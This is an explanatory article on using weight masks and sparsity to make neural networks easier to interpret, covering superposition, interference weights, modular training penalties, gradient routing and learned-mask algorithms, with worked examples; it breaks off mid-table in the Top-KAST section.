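# Building sparsity and structure into neural networks with masks, and whether it makes them easier to interpret

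## What a mask is and why sparse connections might be easier to read

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and nobody can yet tell from the billions of weights in a modern language model what the model will do or why. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the steps of computation that lead from a model's input to its output.

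Most interpretability methods try to disentangle a finished network. A smaller line of work, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call interpretability-by-design in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, changes the network so that there is less to disentangle. One of its tools is the mask, an array of zeros and ones that researchers multiply into the network to switch off the parts multiplied by zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) hypothesizes that a network with many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections for each, will be simpler to follow.

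### The parts of a network

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer has many neurons that take the same list, so its weights form a grid, the weight matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input.

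The language models in this literature are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between tokens' vectors. Layers of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. Each coordinate of the stream is called a residual channel.

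Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 nats, and one that always gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

To find out what part of a network does, researchers switch it off and see what gets worse. This is called ablation. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that detects dogs. Without it, an image classifier should do worse on dogs. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation fixes it at its average, which often disrupts the network less. If the activation is normally around 5, setting it to 0 may put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

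A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that someone claims carries out one behaviour. It consists of nodes and the edges that join them, and its size depends heavily on what counts as a node. Some researchers treat a whole attention head as one node. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which reports the OpenAI experiment that trained language models with almost all weights at zero, uses the smallest nodes available. Each neuron, each attention channel, and each point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel is a node, and each nonzero weight is an edge. By that count, the smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges, because it is one neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel.

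### A masked layer, worked by hand

Write $x$ for the list of inputs, $W$ for the weight matrix and $M$ for a mask of the same shape. The masked layer computes

$$y = (M \odot W)\,x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Take four inputs and four neurons, and leave out the nonlinear function for the moment:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0.5&1\\-1&3&1&-2\\0.5&1&-2&1\\1&-1&2&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M\odot W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&1\\-1&3&0&0\\0&1&-2&0\\0&0&2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

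For the input $x=(1,2,0,1)$, the dense layer gives $(1,\,3,\,3.5,\,-0.5)$, where each number is a sum of four products. The masked layer gives $(3,\,5,\,2,\,0.5)$. Its first output is $2\cdot1+1\cdot1$, so explaining it involves two weights instead of four. The mask also changes the outputs. Masking weights that have already been fitted to a task usually makes the layer worse at that task, which is one reason to train with the mask in place, so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones.

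The reduction is larger when layers are stacked. A path is any route from one input, through one middle neuron, to one output. In two dense layers of this size, four paths connect every input to every output, which makes 64 in total. If every neuron keeps only two incoming connections, each output connects to two middle neurons and each of those connects to two inputs. That leaves four paths to each output, or 16 in total.

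| Inputs kept by each neuron | Weights in two layers | Paths into one output | Paths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (dense) | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Halving the weights thus cuts the number of paths to a quarter. If both layers use the same mask $M$, each entry of $M\times M$ counts the paths from one input to one output. The top row is $(1,0,1,2)$, so the first output has one path from the first input, none from the second, one from the third and two from the fourth. The second input therefore cannot affect the first output, whatever values the weights take and whatever nonlinear function each neuron applies.

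Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed paths through real, though very small, transformers that had attention heads but no MLP neurons. They multiplied out the layers to get a sum with one term for each end-to-end path, and argued that a person can study each term by itself.

Sparse connections slow the growth in the number of paths through a network but do not stop it. With $k$ inputs per neuron and $L$ layers, each output has $k^L$ paths leading to it. In a network with ten dense layers of a thousand neurons, that is $10^{30}$ paths per output. Limiting each neuron to twenty inputs still leaves about $10^{13}$. These are too many to read individually, so interpreting a sparse network still requires a method for finding the paths that matter for a given behaviour, which works only if there are few of them.

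### Superposition and interference weights

A short list of paths is also of little use unless we can tell what the neurons along it represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Neurons are easier to interpret when they are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one concept. Many are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, and in large language models monosemantic neurons seem to be the exception.

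Elhage, Hume and colleagues explain this by superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, they seldom collide and the interference does little harm.

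In "Toy Models of Superposition", a tiny network stores more features when each is rarely present, but the stored features can interfere with each other. The network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature at full strength produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours even when they are absent. The readings for the other two are −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. The 0.31 remains as an error unless the network filters it out.

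Elhage, Hume and colleagues hypothesized from results like this that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, much sparser ones. This makes masks appealing, because if a dense model is a compressed form of a large sparse network, one could try training the sparse network directly.

Compression also affects the connections. Suppose one neuron helps represent both French text and open brackets, and training gives it a strong connection to the output "le". The connection is useful for French, but it also links open brackets to "le", only because the two features share a neuron. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use the term interference weights for such connections, which do nothing for the training loss or make it worse. In a preliminary experiment, they packed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starts.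 The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding all the small weights would not solve the problem.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found an interference weight in a very small trained transformer, with a single layer and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out the connections between tokens, features and outputs to get about 331 million "virtual" weights. Among the direct connections from the token "IN", the largest favours "utions" as the next token. That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only do harm, but the model still works because other paths usually outweigh it.

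The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that every dense network contains a small, clean one. Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But in a random sample, roughly half of the weights helped on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the model in the wrong units and that better ones would reveal more sparsity. They may be right, or the computation may not be very sparse.

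### What "sparse" can mean

Researchers use the word "sparse" for several properties, and a network can have one without the others. Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero for every input. The mask $M$ above enforces it. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are nonzero on any one input. A mask that enforces this multiplies the activations, and the network has to recompute it for each input. Circuit sparsity means that most of the features a network uses have no connection to most of the others. Turner and colleagues note that some researchers enforce it with a mask on the virtual weights between features that a separate network has extracted, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

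Activation sparsity does not imply the other two. Suppose only one of the four neurons in the example fires on any given input, but all sixteen weights are nonzero. Each case is easy to trace, but every connection is used somewhere in the dataset. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, are also commonly called "sparse", but Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero. Attention can also be masked, cutting links between tokens so that a head draws on only a few positions, but this leaves the weight matrices as full as before.

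Weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if we treat individual neurons and residual channels as the features, which is a big assumption. If a concept is spread across ten neurons, someone tracing it has to follow the connections of all ten, so the number of connections per neuron doesn't measure how much they have to read.

### The case for masks, and what would count against it

The case for sparse connections begins with the claim that computation becomes tangled because features share neurons and weights, and that they share because the network is short of room. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features, which counts against the claim that features share for lack of room. Barez and colleagues cite the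 same work when they warn that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Shortage of room may well be the main cause, but a wide network with few connections could still contain polysemantic neurons left over from its random starting weights.

The next premise is that having few connections makes it harder for a network to spread one fact across several channels. If five neurons depend on whether the current text is inside a quotation, they need five weights to read that fact from one residual channel, but fifteen if it is spread across three. A network with a fixed number of nonzero weights has to take the extra ten from some other use. Gao and colleagues make the general argument that this constraint makes a model less likely to spread a concept over several channels.

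A weight mask also gives a reason to study single channels. In an ordinary transformer, one can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect a single channel to mean anything. Rotating a weight-sparse model would generally replace its zeros with nonzero weights, so its sparsity depends on the particular channels it uses.

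However, a limit on the number of weights can also encourage sharing, because using one neuron for two behaviours saves the connections a second neuron would need. The premise therefore needs testing. It would fail if sparse models needed circuits as large as those of dense models with the same loss, or if their neurons still mixed concepts as much. Räuker and colleagues cite some evidence for the second possibility, from a study of pruned networks and another of sparse attention, neither of which found individual neurons any easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in their own sparse models, especially on harder tasks, some concepts are still spread across several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be advantageous.

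The last premise, and the one engineering can do least about, is that a person can read computation once it is separated. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may use concepts people have no words for, and a neuron devoted to one of those would be perfectly monosemantic but still hard to understand. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. It would be damaging to find that people could not use small, clean circuits to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or that the circuits differed from what the full model does.

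Researchers don't agree on how to measure interpretability, so whether an experiment supports the idea that sparse connections are easier to read depends on the measure it uses. Gao and colleagues count the edges in the smallest circuit that performs a task, though they say circuit size is only a proxy. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) focuses on explaining single weights, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The result then depends a good deal on whether zero weights count, because a zero needs no explanation and a model that is mostly zeros would start with a very high score. Other researchers ask whether single neurons respond to one concept, or whether a person can use the explanation, for example to predict or correct a mistake.

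The same network can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Räuker and colleagues say that sparse weights make the relations between neurons much simpler to analyse, but may not make the neurons themselves any easier to interpret. A circuit with only a dozen edges can run through neurons that each mix several concepts, and someone who knows every edge may still be unable to predict what the model will do with a new input.

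## Choosing between a designed structure and one left to training

The layer worked by hand in the previous section started from a given mask. In a real network, someone has to choose where the zeros go or have the positions learned in training. Researchers differ in how much of the mask they design and how much they leave to training.

| Choice | What the designer fixes | What training decides |
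|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | Which connections may exist | The values of the remaining weights |
| Penalty on long or crossing connections | Where each neuron sits, or which group it belongs to | Which connections are worth their price |
| Mask on gradients | Which data may change which part | The connections and all the weights |
| Learned mask | How many weights stay nonzero | Which ones, and their values |
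| No mask | Nothing | Everything |

Designing a fixed mask requires knowing a good deal about the task beforehand, but the designer then knows for certain which inputs cannot affect which outputs. Training without a mask doesn't require this knowledge, but researchers can then only look for whatever structure training produces.

### Two tasks in one network

Suppose a network has four inputs and two outputs. The first output should be the gap $|x_1-x_2|$ and the second the gap $|x_3-x_4|$. Two ReLU neurons can compute a gap, because $|a-b|=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. Four hidden neurons are therefore enough, and the designer can reserve two for each task with a block-diagonal mask, whose ones form square blocks along the diagonal:

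$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\odot W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A similar mask on the next layer connects each output only to its own two neurons. For the input $(5,2,1,2)$, the hidden neurons hold $(3,0,0,1)$, which gives the correct outputs, 3 and 1.

The masks remove 12 of the 24 weights without reducing accuracy. They also prevent $x_3$ and $x_4$ from affecting the first output, so a person can study the halves as two separate networks. If each input can take ten values, each half has only 100 possible inputs to check, compared with 10,000 for the whole network.

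If the second task is changed to $|x_1-x_2|+|x_3-x_4|$, an unmasked network still needs only four hidden neurons, because the second output can add up all of them. The block mask disconnects the second output from $x_1$ and $x_2$, so for the input above it gives 1 instead of 4. Training can't fix this. If every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the missing $|x_1-x_2|$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the best constant substitute, 0.5, is wrong by 0.5 on every input.

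The designer could let the second block read $x_1$ and $x_2$ and give it two more neurons. The network would then have six hidden neurons and 18 nonzero weights, but it would compute the first gap twice, and a reader would have to work through the same subroutine twice. Adding two connections from the first pair of neurons to the second output instead would require only four hidden neurons and 14 weights, though the halves would no longer be independent. To choose those connections, the designer must already know that the tasks share a gap, and nobody has a list of such shared subroutines for language.

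### Structural and functional modularity

A network is structurally modular if its weights form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak or missing ones between groups. It is functionally modular if different functions use separate parts of it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence that a network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular.

Researchers can measure structural modularity from the weight matrix alone, but to measure functional modularity they must test what the weights do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) took a trained network and learned a separate weight mask for each subtask to find the weights it needs. If the masks for two subtasks hardly overlap, the subtasks use separate parts of the network.

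An ideal version of this test, applied to the unmasked network for the altered tasks, would keep six weights for the first output and twelve for the second. The masks would share only four weights, the ones that compute the shared gap. In the network that computes the gap twice, the masks would not overlap. That network would count as perfectly modular even though one of its modules contains a complete copy of the other, so low overlap is not always desirable.

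### Masks drawn before training

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, asked whether building modules into a network is enough to make them specialise. They used toy networks to control the separation exactly. In the paper's 2021 version, each network had two modules of 100 recurrent neurons, which feed their activity back to one another over several time steps. The task involved handwritten digits, and the modules needed to exchange only one bit, about whether a digit was odd or even.

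They measured structure with *Q*, the share of connections that stay inside a module minus the share expected if connections were placed without regard to the modules. With two equal modules the expected share is one half, so *Q* cannot exceed 0.5. Two of their three measures of specialisation rose only when *Q* passed 0.49, where about one connection in a hundred crossed between the modules. The third measure, based on learned weight masks, rose at around 0.4, or about one crossing connection in ten. Even by this measure, the modules had to be far more separate than the task's single shared bit might suggest.

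In the published version, Béna and Goodman add that modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mainly when the network's resources were limited. Specialisation also changed over time as information moved through the network, so measuring it at a single moment can mislead. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, a modular design likewise guarantees composition but not specialisation.

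A fixed mask can fail by cutting a connection needed for the task, in which case the loss goes up and the designer sees the problem at once. It can also fail by leaving a few connections between modules, because the network may then perform well while both modules work on both tasks. Accuracy doesn't reveal this second failure, so finding it takes an ablation or a test like the one Csordás and colleagues used.

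The loss of accuracy can be large when the pattern is rigid and few weights remain. *SHUFFLESPARSE* (Tyagi, Young and colleagues, 2025) compared several patterns in ViT-B/16, an image-classifying transformer. Its aim was to find patterns that run fast on graphics processors, so its results show how a fixed pattern affects accuracy, not whether it makes the network easier to interpret. The dense model classified 78.5 per cent of test images correctly. With 90 per cent of the weights at zero, Pixelated Butterfly, a method that fixes its mask before training, reached 73.9 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for the best method that could put its nonzero weights anywhere. At 95 per cent sparsity, the two methods reached 62.5 and 71.7 per cent.

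Tyagi and colleagues attribute the gap to a loss of expressivity, since a rigid pattern permits only a small set of weight configurations. They let training choose the order of each layer's inputs, and therefore which inputs the fixed pattern grouped together. This reduced Pixelated Butterfly's average shortfall from 4.80 to 4.04 per cent, and that of a method with diagonal patterns from 1.92 to 0.97 per cent. Random reordering made almost no difference. Some of the shortfall evidently came from grouping the wrong inputs, but most of Pixelated Butterfly's remained.

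### Making some connections more expensive

A designer who doesn't know which connections a task needs can penalize some of them, so that training keeps them only if their benefit outweighs the penalty. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took this idea from the brain, where long connections use energy and space. In an ordinary artificial network, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't favor placing neurons that work together next to each other.

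Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position, with one row for each layer, and adds a cost to the loss:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum d\,|w|.$$

The sum runs over all weights $w$, and $d$ is the distance between the two neurons that a weight connects. Biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, are also penalized slightly. With the settings Liu and colleagues used for mathematical formulas, the penalty on a connection across the full width of the network is about twenty times the penalty on one straight up. Gradual changes to the weights can leave long connections stuck, so every 200 steps the procedure swaps pairs of neurons within a layer if that shortens the connections. The neurons' weights move with them, so the network still computes the same function.

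One test problem had two outputs with no inputs in common, $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$. Training split the network into two separate parts, one for each output, although nobody had specified the split. Another problem had three outputs that shared the terms $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_3^2$, a case that a block mask handles badly. After training, one hidden layer had exactly three active neurons, one for each square, which the outputs shared.

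Performance fell only slightly in most of the tests. Accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. The loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074 on the independent formulas, and almost eightfold on the shared squares, though from only 0.000011.

The same experiments show why it is risky to judge modules by eye. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59, so that the count starts again from zero after 58. A picture of its connections showed three parallel branches, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. This suggests that the branches can't each do the task alone, although Liu and colleagues compare them to voters who correct one another's errors. A person therefore can't explain one branch and ignore the rest. In another network, trained to infer the slope of a line from an example, no single neuron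 represented the slope, and the researchers had to read it from pairs of neurons.

Adding random noise of only about one millionth to the starting weights also noticeably changed the layout, though it remained tree-like. The penalty shrinks weights but does not necessarily make them zero. The diagrams include every weight and look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. All of these were toy networks that trained on a laptop processor in two hours at most. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do.

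Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, dropped the geometry and penalised connections between groups directly. They assign each layer's inputs and outputs to clusters and define clusterability as the share of the squared weights that stays inside a cluster:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

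Splitting the dense matrix $W$ from the previous section into its first two and last two neurons gives $C = 24.25/33.75$, or 0.72. Golechha and colleagues used four equal-sized clusters and subtracted $\lambda C$ from the loss, with $\lambda=40$, to reward clusterability. The designer has to choose the layers and the number of clusters but doesn't need to know what each cluster should do.

A network can have a high $C$ even when its clusters are not well separated. The formula squares the weights, so a hundred weights of 0.1 between clusters count the same as one weight of 1. It is also a ratio, so it rises when the weights inside clusters grow, even if those between clusters stay the same. Researchers who find a high $C$ therefore also need to check what the clusters do.

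Golechha and colleagues made two such checks by ablation. They switched off all clusters but one to see whether that cluster was sufficient for a task, and switched off one cluster alone to see whether it was necessary. In a network classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, arbitrarily grouped clusters in an ordinary network also specialised in classes. In the language model Gemma, trained further on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialise in either the modular or the ordinary version, and the modular version performed worse. In a modular GPT-2, no single cluster could predict the right answer for 80 per cent of the samples.

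When Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that made no difference to a CIFAR-10 class, the circuits left in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in the modular network. The penalty acted on only 1,024 connections between clusters, out of 271,424 parameters. Removing those connections cannot by itself explain the difference, so training must have rearranged the rest of the network as well. An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha and colleagues, 2024), reported that the clusters learned disjoint circuits. The later paper covers more models and concludes that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

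An independent rerun supports that conclusion. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) applied the clusterability penalty to a network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.7 per cent. Knowing which of four modules responded most strongly gave 0.049 nats of information about a photograph's class, compared with 0.036 in the ordinary network. The maximum possible with four modules is 1.39 nats.

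Rossigneux and Haroun raised this figure to 0.649 by making the modules compete. For each photograph, only the module with the strongest response stays on, and extra terms in the loss favour a confident choice for each photograph and equal use of the modules overall. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent. However, the network may not depend most on the module that responds most strongly. When they switched off a module in that layer, accuracy on the classes assigned to it fell 11.0 percentage points further than on other classes, hardly different from 10.6 in the ordinary network. One layer later, competition had a clear effect, with a difference of 18.2 points against 6.8 in the ordinary network.

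Competition in an earlier layer reduced accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun say this is because features there are still too general, and choosing one module throws away useful shared computation. As with the shared gap, a designer who separates modules has to guess where in the network the tasks stop sharing computation.

### Deciding what data may change

Designers can often say which examples belong together more easily than which connections those examples need. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to mask the gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight and that are computed backwards from the loss. The designer supplies a mask for each kind of data, and its zeros stop the gradients from reaching parts of the network that this data should not change. The masks don't alter the forward pass, in which the network computes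 its answer, so they remove no connections and leave the weight matrices as dense as before.

Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input. The network encoded each picture of a handwritten digit as 32 numbers. The researchers trained the top half of the code only on digits 0 to 4 and the bottom half only on digits 5 to 9. A penalty on the size of the numbers in the code encouraged the halves to specialise.

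To check the result, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone, without letting its training affect the code. It reproduced 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is good evidence of separation because it tests whether the bottom half lacks information about 0 to 4, as well as whether it contains information about 5 to 9. Training would not have produced this separation on its own. An autoencoder trained on only one set of digits can reconstruct the other set quite well, so the two sets share many useful features.

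In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers reserved a single residual channel for the word "California". Whenever "California" was the next word to predict, the gradient could pass through only this channel in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output directions most closely aligned with the channel were those for "California" and its variants, followed by those for other words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Adding a number to the channel made the model write about California.

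The channel also picked up "Oregon" and "Texas," although Cloud and colleagues had not routed those words to it. They call this effect absorption, and it is useful when a designer can label only some of the relevant data. It also makes the label "California" only roughly right, because the channel carries related words too. The list of words does not show that other channels are free of the California concept. Text about California can still train any part of the model when the word itself is not the one being predicted, and every part can use information from every other during the forward pass. One could check whether the concept is also present elsewhere by ablating the channel, or by trying to recover it from the rest of the model, as the separate decoder did with digits.

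The designer needs to know in advance which concepts matter and have labels for at least some examples of each. That is reasonable for a few chosen topics, but a designed structure doesn't help with concepts nobody thought to label.

### Fixing only the number of connections

A learned mask requires much less of the designer, who sets a limit on the number of nonzero weights. The training procedure chooses their positions, for example by repeatedly keeping the largest weights. The OpenAI language models described in the previous section use learned masks. According to Zhang, their smallest circuits for simple next-token tasks had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with the same training loss.

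Unlike a block mask, a limit on the number of weights can favour solutions that share work between tasks. In the two-task example, a limit of 14 weights allows the solution that computes the gap once and uses it twice, but rules out the 18-weight solution that computes it twice. However, such a limit can also encourage unrelated concepts to share a neuron (see the previous section). A researcher cannot detect this from the weight count and has to look at what the neurons respond to. A learned mask also has no labelled modules, so somebody has to find the part of the network that performs a given task.

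### Leaving the structure to training

These methods all rest on the assumption that ordinary training does not already produce enough structure. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested this on trained networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into groups with as little weight between them as possible, then did the same for copies of the network with the weights shuffled. Shuffling only moves the weights around, so any difference must come from their arrangement. The image classifiers trained on the large ImageNet dataset were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

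Smaller networks gave less consistent results. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) removed the smallest weights from its networks, then compared each network with shuffled copies of itself. All the networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clusterable than their copies, as were two thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, only one was more clusterable than its copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. Networks trained briefly on random data, from which they could learn nothing, were no more clusterable than chance once the researchers accounted for the removed weights. This suggests that clusters come from learning something about the data, not from training alone.

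Golechha and colleagues call ordinary networks "highly enmeshed", which is compatible with Filan and colleagues' finding that a network can be reliably more clustered than its shuffled copies. When Golechha and colleagues divided a layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters, $C$ was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. This means 40 per cent of the squared weight still ran between the clusters, which is far too much for a person to study one cluster and ignore the other.

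It's also unclear which clusters to look for. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped neurons either by their relation to the input or by their relation to the output, and the two methods gave largely different groups. They also found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, made networks much more modular. So some of the structure that emerges in training depends on settings that engineers chose for other reasons.

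The best argument for leaving the weights alone comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of circuits in ordinary dense language models. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Many researchers train one because they assume that the model's own neurons are too polysemantic to use. Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate which neurons affect an answer, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

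They also studied questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as finding the city's state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer. This analysis required no additional training, so it avoids both the computation needed to train a sparse model and the risk of designing the wrong structure.

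These results weaken the claim that researchers must rebuild a model before its neurons are useful. But matching sparse autoencoders shows only how the neurons compare with another method, and the neurons in a small circuit may still be polysemantic. Counting neurons also leaves out their connections. The 100 neurons in the verb circuit belong to a dense model, and each reads from nearly every residual channel, so explaining why one fires may still require accounting for thousands of weights.

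## How a mask is learned during training

When the designer fixes only the number of connections, the training procedure has to determine where they go. Researchers developed most of the algorithms for this to make networks smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them, and they judged the algorithms by accuracy and computation. Researchers who want readable networks have adopted these algorithms, but a mask that saves computation won't necessarily leave a network that a person can understand.

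### Why gradient descent cannot set a mask directly

Ordinary training changes each weight by a small step that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A mask entry has to be 0 or 1, so it can't take small steps. One could give each entry an adjustable score $s$ and switch the connection on whenever $s$ is above zero. But raising the score from −0.3 to −0.2 leaves the connection off and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. As Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, point out, a hard threshold has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and an infinite one at the threshold itself, so no gradient can flow through it.

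Trying every mask is infeasible because $n$ weights have $2^n$ possible masks. Testing the effect of switching each entry individually would take a separate run of the network for each weight at every training step.

Another option is to draw each entry $m$ at random, making it 1 with probability $p=\sigma(a)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $L$ is the loss on that draw, then $(m-p)L$ is on average equal to the gradient of the expected loss with respect to $a$. But every entry in the network shares the same $L$, so the effect of any one connection is hard to separate from the effects of all the others. Louizos, Welling and Kingma rejected this estimator in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (2017) because its estimates vary so much that reducing the variation takes extra models or extra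 runs of the network.

### Keeping the largest weights

The simplest solution is to use no scores at all and let the size of each weight decide. Gao and colleagues train their sparse language models this way. After every step, they keep the $k$ largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and set the others to zero:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(w-\eta\,g).$$

Suppose a neuron has four inputs, with ideal weights $(1,\,-0.5,\,0.8,\,0.1)$. For simplicity, the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the weights in use and the ideal ones, so the gradient for each weight is its value in use minus its ideal value. Only two weights can be kept, and the best pair is the first and third, which gives a loss of 0.13.

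Suppose the weights are $(1,\,-0.5,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ when masking begins. The mask keeps the first and second, leaving $(1,\,-0.5,\,0,\,0)$ and a loss of 0.325. With a learning rate of 0.25, the next step raises the third weight from zero to $0.25\times0.8=0.2$. This is smaller than 0.5, so the mask sets the weight back to zero. The same thing happens at every later step, so training never reaches the better pair.

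A zeroed weight can return only if a single step takes it past the smallest surviving weight. Here that would require a learning rate above 0.625. Gao and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that bases each step on running averages of past gradients, and they keep those averages for zeroed weights too. A persistent gradient can therefore make the step larger, but the weight still starts from zero each time. Zeroed weights can also return more easily when many surviving weights are close to zero, because the step they need is then smaller. Gao and colleagues still believe that their method explores different masks less efficiently than it could.

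Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Top-KAST*, avoid the reset by keeping a hidden copy $\theta$ of all the weights. The network computes with $\alpha$, a masked version of that copy:

$$\alpha_i=\begin{cases}\theta_i & \text{if } i\in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_i}\quad\text{if } i\in B.$$

The set $A$ contains the largest weights, which the network uses. The set $B$ contains these plus the next largest, which the network doesn't use but training still updates. All other weights keep their hidden values and receive no updates. In the example, let $A$ hold two weights and $B$ three:

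| Step | Hidden weights | Weights in use | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | (1, −0.5, 0, 0) | 0.325 |
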